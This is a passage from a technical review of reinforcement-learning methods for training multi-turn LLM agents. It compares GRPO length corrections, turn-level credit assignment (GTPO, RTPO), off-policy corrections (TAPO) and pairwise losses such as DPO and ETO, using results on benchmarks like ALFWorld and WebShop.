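The experimental results fit this calculation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 150 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved.

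| Version | 1.5B | 3B | 3B, mean of two more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.4 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Outcome correction only | 38.3 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Mass correction only | 76.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| Both | 82.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

Using only the outcome correction made the agent worse, while using both corrections gave the best final score in every column. The scores appear to come from a test of 128 tasks, which would give each a sampling error of three to four points. The gain from using both corrections is therefore more certain when compared with using neither than when compared with using the mass correction alone.

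Results are mixed in WebShop, where successes and failures have more similar lengths. Applying both corrections raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%. In two further runs with the smaller model, the average success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.2%. The smaller model's uncorrected score thus differed by 18 points between the two sets of runs, more than any effect of the corrections, although the tests also used different sampling temperatures. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training reward to emphasise complete success and let episodes end only on success, the larger model improved from 64.8% to 73.4%.

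Equal weighting also departs from the policy-gradient formula, which adds up the turns of each trajectory without dividing by its length. Averaging over all tokens in a batch divides every trajectory's sum by the same number, so it doesn't change the direction of the update. The mass correction instead divides each sum by that trajectory's own token count nᵢ, which trains the agent to increase the average of (rᵢ − mean)/nᵢ, with the group's mean held fixed. This favours short successes over long ones, but also long failures over short ones. In the ALFWorld runs with the larger model, episodes still shortened earliest under the mass correction alone, perhaps because the agent began to succeed sooner.

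Developers who want agents to stop earlier can make a trajectory's total weight proportional to its number of turns, as Zhang and colleagues do in AsyncWebRL, so that long failures have a larger effect on the policy. A more transparent solution is to change the reward. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty for every token from a Minecraft agent's reward. The developer can then set the value of brevity separately from how much each trajectory counts in training.

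### Credit for individual turns

GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage, so it shares trajectory-level DPO's difficulty with good turns in bad trajectories. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show what this advantage contains before dividing by the standard deviation:

r(τ) − E r = [ r(τ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ] + [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] + [ V(sₜ) − E r ]

Here Q and V are ordinary expected rewards, without a KL penalty. The middle bracket is the credit due to the turn. The first bracket depends on what happened later, and the last depends on how promising the situation was before the turn.

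Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall but has reached a state from which it succeeds only 20% of the time. It takes an action that raises this chance to 40%, then fails. The three brackets are −0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. They add up to −0.5, so GRPO makes the useful action less probable.

In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) give each turn its own return. Their method, GTPO, gives the last turn a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and gives every turn with a formatting error a penalty of 0.1. Each turn's return is its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns, and GTPO standardises these returns over all turns in the group.

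With γ = 0.9, the turns of a successful three-turn attempt have returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Later turns get more credit than earlier ones, the reverse of DMPO's weights. A formatting error in the second turn changes the returns to 0.72, 0.8 and 1. Without such errors, credit within an attempt depends only on a turn's position, so GTPO can't distinguish a decisive turn from a useless one. Standardising over turns also repeats the distortion that Zhang and colleagues correct, though it matters less here because attempts have at most three turns.

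GTPO also gives failed attempts a partial reward of up to 0.5. An embedding model measures how closely their code resembles that of correct attempts at the same problem, and the reward grows with the similarity.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51.3% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with GTPO and 49.8% after GRPO. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and the published 3.0% is the relative improvement. On two of the five benchmarks, MATH 500 and SVAMP, the original model scored higher without tools than the GTPO agent did with them.

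Ding and colleagues also added the parts of GTPO one at a time and averaged the scores on two of the benchmarks. GRPO scored 43.9%. Adding rewards for individual turns raised the score to 46.2%, adding the discount lowered it to 45.3%, and adding the partial rewards raised it to 46.9%. Most of the gain came with the turn rewards. In their version of GRPO, a formatting error anywhere cancels the reward for the whole attempt, whereas GTPO subtracts 0.1. Part of the gain may come from no longer treating a correct answer with a small formatting error as a complete failure.

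RTPO (Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization), by Li and colleagues, estimates the middle bracket more directly. The agent first completes the task once. RTPO then returns to the state before the last turn, samples several new versions of that turn, and updates the model using their average reward as the baseline. Next, it goes back one more turn, and the updated model writes new versions of that turn and continues each to the end of the task. The process repeats until it reaches the first turn.

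All the versions in a comparison start from the same history, so V(sₜ) − E r cancels, much as the partition function does when DPO compares two actions in one state. The agent practises later turns before learning which earlier ones lead to them, an order that resembles the backward recursion behind M-DPO. Li and colleagues prove that this order leads to an optimal policy if the later turns stay fixed while the earlier ones change. But a single network produces every turn, so an update for the third turn can also change how the agent behaves on the fifth.

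RTPO also needs many additional turns. With seven new versions per turn and continuations that all run to turn T, the agent has to write T + 7T(T + 1)/2 turns, which is 395 for an episode of 10 turns and 8,975 for one of 50. GRPO with eight attempts needs 80 and 400. The additional turns give RTPO a separate comparison for every turn, but their number grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

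An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with RTPO averaged 61.7% on eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions. That is 4.0 points higher than with SeeUPO (57.7%), which also updates turns separately, and 8.0 points higher than with GRPO (53.7%). Li and colleagues report these leads as improvements of 10.76% and 21.50%, which are differences between each method's percentage gain over the untrained model.

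Better credit assignment explains only part of these leads. In the main comparison, GRPO and SeeUPO sampled turns with shortened histories but trained on full ones, so the two probabilities in w were conditioned on different inputs. RTPO used the same history for both. When Li and colleagues gave all methods the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 78.2% for ARPO, the best alternative.

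Having the updated model write new continuations, instead of reusing old ones, seems to help in long searches. It raised correct answers from 24 to 30 out of 103 on GAIA and from 8 to 15 out of 100 on XBench. On HLE, where searches are shorter, correct answers fell slightly, from 261 to 254 out of 2,096.

### Training on attempts from an older model

Developers often update a model several times on the same batch of attempts, so after the first update, the data come from a slightly older model. The ratio w corrects for the change in the current token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of reaching that token's context.

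Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive the full correction for token t. It multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to that point:

Rₜ = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ

The logarithm of Rₜ is the sum of the log-ratios so far, with π_old as the reference policy, which is the same form as DMPO's occupancy ratio. DMPO uses the logarithm in its loss, but the exact correction multiplies the gradient by Rₜ itself, which makes the gradient estimate much noisier.

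To see why, suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Their sum has variance tσ², which grows in proportion to length. The average of each ratio must be 1, and Cai and colleagues show that the variance of their product is then

Var(Rₜ) = exp(tσ²) − 1

If σ = 0.05, a token's probability typically changes by about 5%, and the variance would be 63 at the end of Zhang and colleagues' successful attempt and about 10 million at the end of the failed one. Most long attempts would have almost no influence on the update, and a few would dominate it.

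Cai and colleagues therefore replace the product Rₜ with its t-th root, the geometric mean of its factors. The variance of this mean shrinks as t grows, so they also narrow the clipping limits at later tokens. In one experiment, training was steady with their method, TAPO, but highly unstable with the raw product.

However, taking the root removes most of the correction along with the noise. If the updated model is only a tenth as likely as the old one to write the first 1,000 tokens, the exact weight is 0.1, but the geometric mean is 0.998. TAPO therefore does more to detect drift than to correct for the changed state distribution, because its narrow limits can stop updates on tokens that follow too large an average change.

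A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 41.0% on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with TAPO, compared with 27.7% with GRPO and 40.5% with RIPO, the best rival method. On four coding benchmarks, it averaged 58.6% with TAPO, 52.4% with GRPO and 57.2% with RIPO. Cai and colleagues tested single responses of up to 20,000 tokens, not agents. The formula would also apply to agents, since the probabilities of the environment's replies cancel in the product, but multi-turn training has further sources of instability.

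Xue and colleagues observed gradients that grew explosively in multi-turn training but not in single-turn training, and they traced the problem to tool output. Error messages and numerical results can differ from the text the model was trained on, and the model then generates increasingly improbable tokens on later turns. Masking the tool output doesn't prevent this, because the output remains in the model's context. When an attempt fails, GRPO's clipping sets no upper limit on w, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 during the updates, w reaches 10 and multiplies the token's gradient by 10.

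Discarding every attempt in which a turn contained neither complete code nor a final answer stabilised training, but filtering out attempts with improbable tokens or large ratios did not. With the first filter, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 22.1% for a model trained without tools. Shi and colleagues also got better results in their pairwise experiments after removing degenerate trajectories, so removing such attempts seems useful with either kind of loss.

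### How do these methods compare with pairwise losses?

A pairwise loss avoids the unbounded ratio. In trajectory-level DPO, the factor that multiplies each log-probability's gradient can't exceed β. Training can still collapse, as it did with SDPO when the losing segment was longer than the winning one.

Pairwise losses also make it easier to reuse data. ETO trains on each round of pairs three times, and M-DPO even benefited from attempts by the previous model. Policy-gradient methods can make a few updates on one batch, but then need new attempts. Zhang and colleagues sampled 19,200 ALFWorld attempts per training run. Even at only 14 turns each, that would be about 270,000 turns written by the model. Gao, Sun and colleagues counted 30,000 model calls for generating ETO's data on the same benchmark, a ninth as many. Training the Minecraft agent of He and colleagues on 30 tasks took more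 than half a million environment interactions.

ETO's lower count doesn't include the expert trajectories that ETO depends on. Zhang and colleagues started from general chat models and used only the environment's rewards, so GRPO can suit a task that has a reliable automatic score but no expert. If people can only say which of two conversations they prefer, a pairwise loss can use their answers directly, while GRPO first needs a reward model or another way to turn those answers into numbers.

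Neither pairwise nor policy-gradient losses consistently did better in studies that ran both on the same agent tasks. ETO, a pairwise method, beat PPO in all of Song and colleagues' tests, most clearly in ALFWorld. In Chen and Yuille's experiments, ETO also beat GRPO on tool calls but did much worse with simulated customers. Their own pairwise method, which compares single actions, did about as well as GRPO with those customers, and its training steps took about an eighth of the time. ETO's weak result therefore doesn't show that pairwise losses in general fail when users reply unpredictably.

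Separate studies suggest that reinforcement learning results on ALFWorld have improved since the early PPO experiments. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, Gao, Sun and colleagues reported 65.5% for ETO on seen tasks, and Zhang and colleagues reported 73.4% for GRPO, or 82.8% with both corrections. But Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 turns instead of 30, and the teams used different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone.
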